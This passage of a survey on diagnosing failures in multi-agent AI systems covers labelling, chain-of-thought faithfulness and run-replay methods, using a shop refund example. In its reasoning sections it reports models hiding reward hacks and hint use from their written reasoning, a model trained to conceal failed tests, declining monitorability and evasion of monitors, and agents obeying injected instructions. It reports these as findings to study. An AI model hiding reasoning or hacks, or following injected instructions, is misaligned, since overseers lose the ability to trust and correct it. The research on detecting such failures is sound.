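where Acc(f) is the reader's step accuracy and A_pos is the accuracy of always naming the first, middle or last step, whichever does best. By this measure, the shortcut is a much smaller problem on Who&When. The best positional rule there scores 12% on the Magentic-One runs and 16% on the automatic teams. The original results on Magentic-One, at 7.0% to 8.8%, were below even that, so those readers would have done better by always naming the last step. A step accuracy of 51.6% on the automatic teams is a gain of about 36 points, which no trick with positions explains. The τ-bench runs also involve one agent serving one customer, and whether long multi-agent runs have the same weakness remains untested.

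### Labels from injected errors

Researchers can avoid disputes between annotators by causing the failure on purpose. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a run that succeeded, replays it exactly up to a chosen step, injects one error there and lets the agents continue. According to *ReCast*, *Who&When Pro* keeps the run only if the injected error makes it fail. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 source benchmarks, and the researchers know where the error entered each run.

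Models do far better on these runs. In the comparison by Su and colleagues, Qwen3.8-Max found the step by plain reading in 72.4% of the multi-agent text runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro found it in 70.4%. On Who&When, the same two models found it in between 10% and 22% of runs. Cleaner labels may account for some of that gap, but injected errors may also be easier to spot because they look different from natural ones.

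Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found good evidence for this. They trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and gave it only one step at a time, so it could not compare a step with anything before or after it. They tested it on the two agent systems whose runs include reasoning text, and it identified the faulty step in 100% of runs from ALFAgent and 95% of runs from the other. GPT-4.1, given whole ALFAgent runs, identified the faulty step in 58.8% of them. Xu and Gao acknowledge that a careful reader might also spot some of these errors from a single step, since the text may state the mistake plainly.

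ALFAgent's runs contain an even simpler clue. In 310 of 311 runs, the agent's reasoning text stops right after the injected error, because the steps generated after it contain no reasoning. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored between 99.7% and 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, these models lost between 31 and 99 points, while models without such training lost at most 9. A company that buys a diagnostic model because of its benchmark score could therefore get one that locates errors by finding where the reasoning text stops.

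The audit also gives some support to the transcript view. Another benchmark, AFTraj, mixes injected errors with mistakes that agents made by themselves. A word classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 therefore did not depend on signs left by the injection, and it worked at least as well on natural errors, which are the kind the shop would have.

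### A cause or something that came along with it

Even with better labels and better readers, a finished transcript would still contain everything that happened before the failure, including mistakes that made no difference. In *VERSE*, only 35.7% of injected faults turned the run into a failure. Repeating a retry loop did so in 99.2% of cases, but cutting text from the agent's context did so in only 0.4%. A reader who finds shortened context in a failed run has found a real defect, but probably not the cause of the failure.

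Failed runs often contain several errors that could have caused the failure. In TRAIL, a benchmark whose annotators marked every error they saw, 81.1% of 143 traces contained more than one, with an average of four. To identify one as the cause, a reader has to estimate what would have happened without each error, and the transcript contains no direct evidence about that.

Reading the refund trace closely can't settle whether the planner copied the 90 euros from the policy agent's message or from the order. If it copied them from the order, retrieving the current policy at step 3 would have changed nothing, so step 3 would drop out of the set C(τ) and the decisive step would be step 5, even under the Who&When definition. The planner's reasoning text, if the shop recorded it, might mention the policy, but that would be evidence only to the extent that the text is faithful to what the model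 did.

### Reading to narrow the search

Defenders of the transcript view can accept all this and read the trace only to choose which steps to test. Rerunning a 50-step run ten times from every step would take 500 reruns. Narrowing the list to five steps cuts that to 50, but this helps only if the real cause is among the five.

*DCFA*, from September 2026, shows how a reader can build such a list. A language model works through the log in four stages:

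1. It lists every step that looks wrong, with a reason for each.
2. It draws a graph of which steps depended on which. An arrow from one step to another requires that the earlier step came first, that the later one would not have happened without it, and that the earlier step was enough to bring the later one about.
3. It uses the graph to choose a likely decisive step.
4. It examines the neighbouring steps in the graph. For each, it writes a version of the log that is correct up to that point, estimates how the run would then have ended, and moves its choice if another step seems to matter more.

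On Who&When, this improved step accuracy by up to 8.27% over earlier methods. The method uses the vocabulary of causal experiments, but the language model only predicts the outcomes and nobody reruns the agents, so the paper's term "causal-inspired" is fair.

For the refund, the method would probably list steps 3 and 5 and draw arrows from step 3 to step 4 and from step 5 to step 6. The arrow from step 4 to step 5 is the difficult one because it depends on whether the planner would have ordered 90 euros without the policy agent's message, and any answer from the model would be a guess. But an engineer who sees the graph knows to test this by changing the figure in the message to 40 euros, letting the planner continue, and checking what it orders.

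A reader's confidence can also indicate which of its diagnoses need such a test. In *VERSE*, the reader was 95% accurate on the 45% of cases where its confidence was above 0.85. An engineer could act on those diagnoses at once and use reruns only for the others.

Evidence that reading and testing work well together is still modest. When Chen and colleagues let an agent check its candidates by rerunning the system, step accuracy on TraceElephant rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. That may understate the benefit, because the labels come from people who read the traces. If a rerun showed that the annotators had blamed the wrong step, the agent's correct answer would be marked wrong. *ReplayRCA* avoids this problem by scoring a diagnosis on whether acting on it makes the run succeed.

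## The reasoning view: the agent's own recorded reasons

The refund transcript doesn't establish where the planner got the figure of 90 euros. The planner's model probably wrote out some reasoning before it ordered the payment, and the shop may have logged that reasoning. Suppose the log contains these sentences: "The policy agent reports a full refund for opened goods. This matches the order price. I will instruct the payments agent to send 90 euros." People who hold the reasoning view would treat this text as the best available explanation. Unlike a later diagnosis, the text existed before the payment, so it may have helped cause the payment.

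How much trust it deserves depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasons reflect what produced the action.

### Why the working might contain the reasons

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* for reading this text, which researchers call the chain of thought. Their main argument is that models need to write out their working to do hard tasks. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks that pass information through a fixed sequence of layers for each token they produce. Information can return from a late layer to an early one only through the tokens the model writes. A long chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. Models learn to write from human language, so by default people can understand what they write.

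Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when a task doesn't require it. Korbak and colleagues quote models that wrote "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". An auditor who found the second sentence in the payments agent's log would know to check the website. During training, developers also typically reward a reasoning model for its final answer without grading its reasoning, so the reasoning may include things that the model has learned to leave out of its answers.

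The argument about working memory does not apply to the refund because the task is too easy. A model can copy a figure from a message without writing anything first, so the shop depends on the planner's habit of thinking out loud, which Korbak and colleagues consider less robust than a need to do so.

Fewer tasks now also require models to write out their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a maths problem models could solve with no written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

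### Hints that models use without mentioning them

To test faithfulness, researchers need to know what influenced the model, so they plant the influence themselves. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at a particular answer. When a model's answer changed to the hinted one, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

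Both models are now old, but researchers still use the design. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six types of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. Five of the types added text to the question, and these changed the model's answer to the hinted one in 10,276 cases. An LLM judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the size of the model explained little of the difference. The type of hint mattered a good deal:

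| Content of the hint | Cases | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this answer as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Somebody took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

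The top two rows are probably the most relevant to multi-agent systems, because a message from another agent is more like an expert's opinion than a stolen answer key. For example, a planner could follow the policy agent's figure but give a different reason for the payment.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, against 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possibly an updated model. The choice of classifier also matters, as a different one gave an overall rate of 82.6% on the same 10,276 cases. Young's higher rates therefore don't show that models have become more faithful since 2025.

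### Incomplete, invented and ineffective reasons

A low score on a hint test doesn't indicate what is wrong with the reasoning. The planner's text could mislead the shop in several ways, and each requires a different test:

| Fault | Example in the refund run | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The reason is incomplete | The policy agent's message mattered, but so did the customer's remark about ten years of loyalty, which the text omits | Remove the remark, run the planner many times, and compare the amounts |
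| The model invented the reason afterwards | The model had settled on the order price before it wrote anything, and then cited the policy to justify it | Make the model decide without writing, and see whether it still orders 90 euros |
| The reason had no effect | The text notes that the document looks old, and the planner pays anyway | Replace the sentence, let the model continue, and see whether the payment changes |

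An incomplete reason can still be useful. If it mentions the old policy and the shop deletes that policy as a result, that may prevent most of the wrong refunds. But if the reason was invented afterwards, the shop could end up repairing something that played no part in the payment.

The test for invented reasons can raise suspicion but can't prove that the reasons were invented, because a model that orders 90 euros without writing out its reasoning might still have used that reasoning when it did write it. A model's internal activations provide stronger evidence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites an experiment called "Reasoning Theater", in which researchers read these activations and found that some models settled on an answer early and then kept writing reasoning that didn't affect it.

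Altering an agent's recorded reasoning can show whether that reasoning affected its answer. According to Young, an earlier study of Claude models tested this by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, then checking whether the answer changed. The effect varied substantially between tasks, so a shop can't assume that a result from maths problems also holds for refunds.

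### An influence that the reasoning carries but doesn't mention

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that a model's written reasoning can be an unreliable guide even when the model needs it to reach an answer. Researchers had argued that the text becomes reliable on such hard tasks, because a model that can't reach an answer without writing can't have settled on it beforehand and then invented reasons for it.

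In one of their experiments, the open model Qwen3-8B diagnosed thyroid conditions from patients' records. The researchers kept only the cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without written reasoning. They then removed one detail from the record, such as the patient's sex, and sampled a thousand reasoning texts with the detail and a thousand without it. If *p*₁ is the share of right diagnoses with the detail and *p*₀ the share without it, then

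R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is a lower bound on the share of right diagnoses that the detail influenced. They compare R with the share π of those diagnoses in which the reasoning gave the detail as a reason. The score is π / R, capped at 1, and a lower score means that the text leaves out more of the influence.

The shop could apply the same score to the customer's remark about loyalty. Suppose the planner orders 90 euros in 50% of runs with the remark and 40% of runs without it. R is then (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.2, so the remark influenced at least a fifth of the 90-euro orders. If the reasoning cites loyalty in only 5% of those orders, the score is 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25.

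In the thyroid experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. Both scored close to zero because they almost never appeared among the stated reasons.

Bürger and colleagues then tested how these details affected the model's answers. They took reasoning written without the detail, stopped it at the point where the model's answer no longer changed, inserted the detail and asked for an immediate answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the other entry. Most of the influence therefore seems to have come from changes in the model's written reasoning, even though that reasoning didn't name the detail.

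These results come from harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters. Bürger and colleagues still expect the reasoning text to become informative when a behaviour requires many consecutive reasoning steps devoted to it. If they are right, an agent planning an elaborate fraud would probably reveal it in its written reasoning, while an agent with a slight bias towards loyal customers might not.

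The method also describes a large set of runs only as a whole. In the shop's example, the outcome depended on the remark for at least a fifth of the 90-euro orders, but nobody can tell whether this customer's order was one of them.

### Testing one sentence at a time

The method in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives a more local answer, because it starts from one particular reasoning text and measures how much each sentence affected the result:

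1. Split the text into sentences.
2. Return to the point just before one sentence and have the model continue from there many times, writing a new sentence and everything after it.
3. Keep the continuations in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original.
4. Compare their final answers with those of continuations that keep the original sentence.

Suppose an engineer tests how much the planner's sentence about the policy agent affects the decision. With the sentence in place, 90 of 100 continuations order 90 euros. When the planner writes something different at that point, 85 of 100 still do. The policy would then look like a minor reason, although the text mentions it first. If only 20 of 100 still ordered 90 euros, the sentence would matter a great deal.

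In the paper's maths problems, the influential sentences tended to be ones where the model planned its next move or reconsidered earlier work. An example for the planner would be "I should check the date of this document."

An idea may be important despite a low score, since the model may write it again two sentences later. The method is also little help in finding causes that the text never mentions, such as the remark about loyalty. And it takes a lot of compute, because 100 continuations for each of 50 sentences means generating 5,000 in total. Researchers who hold the experimental view apply the same approach to whole steps of a run.

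The engineer also needs the original reasoning and a model that can continue from the middle of it. Many commercial services provide neither.

### Newer models are harder to monitor

Many researchers now measure monitorability instead of faithfulness. Bürger and colleagues use a definition from evaluations developed at OpenAI. Monitorability is how accurately a monitor, usually another language model, can predict a chosen property of an agent's actions. The property may be an influence on the decision, such as whether the old policy affected the refund amount; a step in the process, such as whether the planner compared dates; or a feature of the outcome, such as whether the refund was too large. Reasoning can omit a lot and still be enough for such predictions.

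*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a simpler measure, in which a language model grades the text on legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text includes all the reasoning needed for the answer). The paper found that models at the time were typically monitorable on tasks that required written reasoning.

Results from 2026 are less encouraging. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this lack of control as a safeguard, because a model that can't choose what its reasoning contains can't easily hide anything there. But a later model, GPT-6 Astra, showed a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to its model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

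OpenAI adds that its findings about Astra evading monitors come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to do so. Overall, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. A shop whose planner has no reason to hide anything may therefore see a smaller decline. But AISI found a similar trend in its tests of frontier models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

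In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that better base models and some architecture changes increase what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase a model's control over what it writes. The paper treats both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

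Training can also damage the reasoning text directly. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways, including pressure from a monitor during training and accidental grading of the reasoning. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the model's reasoning affected its reward. Some of the model's solutions were reward hacks, which exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning didn't affect the reward, that share stayed about the same.

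Developers may be able to repair some of this damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that rewards reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict. The method doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so the model doesn't learn to fool a particular monitor. It was tested on a small model that earlier training had taught to conceal failed programming tests. The share of the model's hacks that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Most hacks still went undetected, and only someone able to retrain a model can use the method, so the shop can't apply it to a model it rents.

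### What the log holds instead

The shop may not have the planner's original reasoning at all. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares what the main providers returned as of September:

| Provider | What the customer's software receives |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | a summary of the reasoning |
| Anthropic | one of three display modes, including one with the raw reasoning |
| Google Vertex AI | a cryptographically signed value, although the web console displays the reasoning |
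| AWS Bedrock | whatever the underlying provider supplies |

A summary can omit the sentence an investigator needs. If the planner wrote that the policy "looks old but probably still applies", a summary might reduce this to "checked the refund policy". An engineer also can't run *Thought Anchors* on the summary, because the model never continued from it, or on the signed value, because it contains no readable reasons.

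Providers have a legitimate reason to withhold the reasoning text. Korbak and colleagues note that if customers can read it, developers may come under pressure to train it to look safe, which could make it less informative. They don't recommend for or against showing it. Withholding the text to keep it useful to the provider's own monitors may leave the shop, and the customer who complains to it, with almost none of the reasoning.

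Logging software can't recover reasoning that the provider withholds. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes searching the model's output for markers, tags or fields with names such as "plan" or "reflection". The search finds nothing if the output has none of these.

Tools such as Watson generate the missing reasons. For the refund, Watson might produce "The planner accepted the policy agent's figure of 90 euros" or, just as easily, "The planner refunded the order price", because the inputs and outputs fit both. Its text can suggest what to test, but the shop shouldn't store it in the same field as reasoning written by the planner's model.

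The same caution applies if an employee asks the planner the next day why it paid 90 euros. The model has no memory of the computation, so it reads whatever the software has kept of the conversation and writes a plausible account, much as an LLM judge would. The answer may well be right, but its coming from "the same agent" is little reason to trust it more.

### Reasons that rest on another agent's reasons

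In a multi-agent system, an agent's account of its reasons can be faithful and still explain a decision poorly. Suppose the planner ordered a 90-euro refund because the policy agent recommended it, and wrote exactly that. The planner received only the figure, the document and its date, so the rest of the explanation, why the policy agent chose that document, has to be found in the policy agent's work. The search tool may have ranked the old policy first, or the customer's request for "a full refund" may have influenced the choice.

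In Young's results, a keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. In most multi-agent systems, agents send each other something like the final answer. A subagent could therefore record the real influence on its decision in its reasoning but leave it out of the message it sends.

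Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt asked for exactly one answer, and a reply of little more than a letter has no room for a reason. The shop could reduce the gap by telling its agents to include their reasons in their messages, although those reasons may also be incomplete or invented.

The losses also accumulate. In a hypothetical chain of three agents that pass a decision along, if each agent's text mentions the influence that mattered 70% of the time, independently of the others, all three texts mention it in only 0.7³, or about 34%, of runs. The studies by Young and by Bürger and colleagues tested single models on self-contained questions, so their rates may not carry over to agents that exchange messages.

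The shop's best option is to log every agent's reasoning and link each text to the messages that the agent read and sent. An investigator can then move from the planner's reason to the policy agent's. This isn't possible if the system records only the messages, because every agent's reasoning is then missing, or if an outside supplier runs the policy agent and returns only its recommendation.

### Evidence from inside the model

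The planner's activations could provide information that is missing from its text. A probe of these activations might show that the model had chosen 90 euros before it wrote anything about the policy, which would suggest that the stated reason was invented. Probes could also be useful for models that reason in continuous internal states instead of words, since these models produce no written reasoning to log.

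*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares a probe with monitors that read text at detecting whether a model relied on a hint. On maths problems, where this reliance shows up as a mismatch in the working, the text monitors did as well as the probe. For models that reason in internal states, the researchers converted those states into text and trained monitors on it. These monitors matched the probe on maths but not on general questions.

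Ordinary traces leave out activations partly because of their size. A modest model with 36 layers, each producing 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, generates about 295 kilobytes of activations per token. A history of 10,000 tokens would need about 3 gigabytes, while its text would take up roughly 40 kilobytes. If the shop ran an open model itself, it could store only the exact tokens and the model version, then run the tokens through the network again whenever somebody had a question. With a hosted model, the activations stay on the provider's servers, and the customer can't recompute them without the weights.

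Even with the activations, the shop would have to show that the planner used the information a probe detects. A probe might show that the activations encoded the old policy's age, but the planner could have encoded it without it affecting the decision, just as it could have written "this document looks old" and paid anyway. To find out, an engineer has to change the activations or the date itself and see whether the payment changes.

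## The experimental view: replaying a run with one step changed

The experimental view recommends changing one step of a run and replaying it, for example by changing the date on the old policy and rerunning the planner. An engineer can use dashboards, audits, transcripts and recorded reasoning to guess what would have changed the payment, but on this view only a rerun can test the guess.

### The case for an executed test

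Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that someone who labels a run by reading its finished transcript can't tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. They point out that in the runs behind MAST, the best-known list of failure modes, verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs". The shop's planner may likewise skip the date check in every run, including the thousands in which it pays the right amount.

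An analysis of the safety benchmark ActBench shows how easily a pattern can mislead. Harmful instructions in ActBench reach an agent by different routes, such as a file or the response of an online service. Service responses carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks used that route. After adjustment for the type of risk and the method of attack, the odds ratio between the routes was 1.15 (95% interval 0.63 to 2.02), so the data can't show that either route is more dangerous.

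Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a stricter standard. The researcher freezes a run at a chosen step, in a state the software can resume from, and changes only the history the agent sees. The same agent then continues, and the researcher compares the result with continuations under the unchanged history. They also want researchers to measure the rate of replay fidelity for the frozen state.

Few studies come close to this kind of replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders classify 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found 22 papers that changed an agent's history or state partway through a run, and the other found 13. Only one paper by the first count, and three by the second, restored a state the software could execute and let the same agent continue. These counts are rough because the coders worked from summaries. Nobody has yet run the full experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp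 designed.

### Three meanings of "replay"

In its weakest sense, replay means playing back a log without running any agent code. This helps a reader follow the refund but can't show what would have happened with a different policy.

Software can also re-execute the agents' code while supplying the recorded result of every model and tool call. This rebuilds the agents' state at any step and can expose faults in the code, such as a function that cuts the date off a message. But the model's decisions can't change, because they come from the recording.

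To learn what an agent would have done if something had been different, an engineer has to branch the run. The software rebuilds the run up to a chosen step, the engineer makes a change, and live models and tools run the rest. The tool in *Repair or Resample?* works this way, and abandons the replay if any request before the branch differs from the recorded one. Other tools load a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agents' state, instead of re-executing the earlier steps.

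### ActiveGraph: rebuilding a run from its log

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an open-source system for running agents that can branch a run with little overhead. Most agent software keeps its working state in memory and writes a separate log, but ActiveGraph treats the log as the authoritative record. The current state is a graph of objects and relations that the software can always recompute by processing the log from the beginning. Components react to changes in this graph by adding new events to the log, each with a pointer to the event that caused it.

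Replay depends on recognising a request that the log already answers:

1. When a component calls a model, ActiveGraph puts the request into a standard form and hashes all of it, including the instructions, messages, model name, tool definitions and required output format.
2. It stores the response in the log under that hash. For a tool call, it uses the tool's name and a hash of the arguments.
3. During a replay, the components issue their requests again. If a hash matches, ActiveGraph returns the stored response and makes no live call.

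ActiveGraph's two replay modes handle mismatches differently. In permissive mode, a request with no match goes to the live model and the answer becomes a new event, so an engineer who has edited the planner's instructions can see the consequences. In strict mode, ActiveGraph compares the new events with the recorded ones and stops with an error at the first difference, so an auditor can confirm that the log produces the recorded run.

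A strict replay can succeed only if the components' own code is deterministic. Components must not read the clock or generate random numbers directly, contact the outside world except through ActiveGraph's tools, or depend on global data that changes between calls. ActiveGraph doesn't check these rules in advance, so a component that reads the clock works normally at first and fails only in strict replay. Even a successful strict replay doesn't show that the model would give the same answers again, because strict replay doesn't call the model.

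ActiveGraph forks a run by copying its log up to a chosen event, serving that part from stored responses, and then making live calls. If an engineer changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, the first 149 steps need no new model calls. The original and the fork share event identifiers up to that point, so anyone can check their common history. The software can also list which objects and relations differ afterwards.

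The switch to live calls also matters when the engineer changes nothing. A planner that restarts from an unchanged history sends the same request as before. If ActiveGraph answered from the log, the planner would order 90 euros every time, and the engineer could not see how much its decisions vary.

Nakajima's demonstration produces 671 events from 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and two runs give identical logs. All responses come from recorded files, so the demonstration shows that the mechanism works but not that forks help anyone find a fault. The paper also leaves open how to order events when several agents write to a shared graph at once, which is a significant gap for multi-agent systems.

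### Editing messages by hand

A branching tool is useful only if people can find edits worth testing. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), Epperson, Fourney and colleagues interviewed five developers at Microsoft. To try any change, the developers had to restart the whole run and often wait a long time for the relevant step, and the error might not recur. The team therefore built AGDebugger, which saves every agent's state before each message. A user can return to any message, edit it or leave it unchanged, and let the agents continue in a new branch.

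The saved state is meant to be only "good enough", so for an agent that browses the web, it includes the page address and scroll position but not the state of programs running inside the page. A checkpoint also cannot undo an action in the outside world, such as sending an email.

In the main user study, eight participants each had 30 minutes to steer a failed run to the right answer. The runs were 71 and 90 messages long, and participants received a list of errors that six earlier participants had identified. Of their 24 edits, 14 added more specific instructions, five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan. Participants rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5 on average, but only two of the eight got the agents to the right answer. Both had edited messages near the beginning of the run.

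Participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had worked. A model may answer differently the second time even without an edit, and in a long history, older messages may influence it more than the edited one does. Epperson and colleagues suggest repeating the same edit several times.

The most common kind of edit also has a weakness as evidence about causes. One participant told the web agent to sort a table before reading the first row. If the run then succeeds, more specific instructions probably help with this task. Success wouldn't show that the original instruction was a mistake, because the edit gave the agent new advice.

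### DoVer: testing a diagnosis automatically

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, adapted AGDebugger so that a language model could do the editing. Their method has four stages:

1. A model splits the failed run into trials, each consisting of a plan and the steps that carried it out.
2. For each trial, it names a suspect agent and step and gives a reason.
3. It turns the suspicion into an edit of the orchestrator's plan or of an instruction to another agent.
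4. The system restores the run at that step, applies the edit and continues live. It does this three times.

Runs are split into trials because a failed run may not have a single decisive step. One run from the Who&When benchmark contained four separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes, and Ma and colleagues found that different edits could each make the same failed run succeed. They reviewed 29 of the benchmark's labels and considered 14 uncertain. GPT-5 agreed with 7% of the uncertain labels and 53% of the others.

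DoVer calls a diagnosis validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed, and refuted if the agents carried out the edit in at least two reruns but still made little or no progress. If they made clear progress but fewer than two reruns succeeded, the diagnosis is partially validated. All other cases are inconclusive, including the many in which the agents didn't follow the edited instruction.

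| Source of the failed runs | Edited trials | Reruns that succeeded | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench tasks in Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA tasks in Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Easier GAIA tasks | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus maths problems | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

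The timing of a correction seems to matter. On the GAIA tasks in Who&When, Ma and colleagues also tried two methods that let a model criticise the finished run and then revise the answer or continue. Neither method corrected any of the 26 failures.

The refuted diagnoses are perhaps the most useful result for the experimental view, because a reader of the transcript could have gone on believing them. One diagnosis was that the web agent had failed to find a data file. DoVer instructed the agent to open the file, and it did, but the run failed again. The agent had already opened the same file in the original run.

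The inconclusive results show how hard it is to run a clean experiment by editing text. In one case, DoVer told the web agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that. After the researchers added one and improved PDF handling, DoVer could solve three previously inconclusive cases. These figures come from agents built on GPT-4o, an old model, and newer agents may follow edited instructions more reliably.

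Other methods describe their changes to a run as interventions but execute only some of them. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces each step of a failed run with up to three corrected versions and reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. On three of its four benchmarks, however, a model predicts whether the corrected run would succeed. The software executes the result only on MBPP, a set of programming problems. CausalFlow repaired 41.2% of failures there, compared with 80.3% for a simple method in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer, though that method made larger changes.

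### Causal Agent Replay: deciding again without new advice

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) avoids the problem of added advice by letting the agent make the same decision again. The method treats a run as a structural causal model, in which each variable depends on earlier ones and on chance. A researcher can therefore replace one variable and generate the later ones again. At step *k*, the agent is in a state *sₖ*, which includes its instructions, its tools and all the messages so far. It draws an action *aₖ* from its policy π, the model's probabilities for each possible action, and receives an observation *oₖ*. The run ends with an outcome *y* between 0 and 1.

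An intervention, written do(·), sets one of these variables by force. Shah defines five:

| Operation | Change at step *k* | Example in the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | none; the agent decides again | the planner reads the same messages and issues a new instruction |
| Force an action | the agent's action | the planner asks the policy agent to confirm the date |
| Replace an observation | the result of a tool call | the search returns the current policy |
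| Edit the context | the history the agent sees | the customer's remark about loyalty disappears |
| Swap the model | the model from this step onward | a different model takes over from the planner's decision |

To allow for chance, Shah's software continues the run *K* times after each intervention and reports the distribution P(*y* | do(·)) with a confidence interval.

Resampling a step also resamples the steps after it, so a change in the outcome may come from a later step. Suppose the engineer resamples step 2, in which the records agent looks up the order, and 13 of 20 continuations still pay 90 euros while the other seven pay 40. The lookup may not be the cause of the difference, because every continuation also includes a new decision by the planner at step 5. If the engineer keeps the original lookup and resamples from step 5, and again gets 13 out of 20, the planner's decision could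 explain the whole effect. When the engineer resamples step 6, all 20 continuations pay 90 euros, because the payments agent follows its instruction.

Shah handles this with the point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In this example, that is step 5, the last point at which a new decision could still have saved the 50 euros. Who&When's definition would select step 3 instead, if correcting the policy would have changed the planner's order. People who accept the same experimental results can therefore blame different agents, depending on which rule they use.

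Resampling can also miss a cause that never varies. If the search always returns the old policy and the planner always accepts the policy agent's answer, every continuation will end in a payment of 90 euros, whichever step it starts from. No step will have a measurable effect, although the old policy may be the entire reason for the payment. To find this cause, the engineer has to suspect the document first and then replace the observation that contains it.

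For failures that require two mistakes, Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players who cooperate. Suppose a wrong payment requires both the old policy and a skipped date check. If the engineer corrects one mistake at a time, each appears fully responsible, and the two shares add up to about 200%. The Shapley value averages the effect of keeping a step's original action across the different combinations of other steps that the software could also leave unchanged. Two equally necessary mistakes then each get half the credit.

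Shah validated these methods only on small simulated processes with known causes. In one, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about 0 for a third, and their sum of 0.909 was close to the correct 0.91. This is good evidence that the software calculates what it should. It is still unknown whether the software finds the right step in real agents, and it does not cover tools with side effects.

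### Four ways to change an agent's history

Editing the context can mean several things, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four kinds of change to an agent's history. Each tests a different explanation:

| Change to the history | Example in the refund run | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repair it | the policy agent's message contains the current policy and 40 euros | the mistake in the message led to the payment |
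| Reattribute it | the same message appears as the planner's own earlier thought | the planner trusts a claim because of its source |
| Replace it with a placebo | harmless text of equal length takes the place of a long customer chat | the content of the chat mattered, not only its length |
| Inject an error | the old policy appears in a run that paid correctly | this error is enough to cause a wrong payment |

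This placebo is a substitute history with the same number of tokens and turns, which controls for the possibility that agents do worse simply because they have more to read. The placebo in *ReplayRCA* is an unchanged restart.

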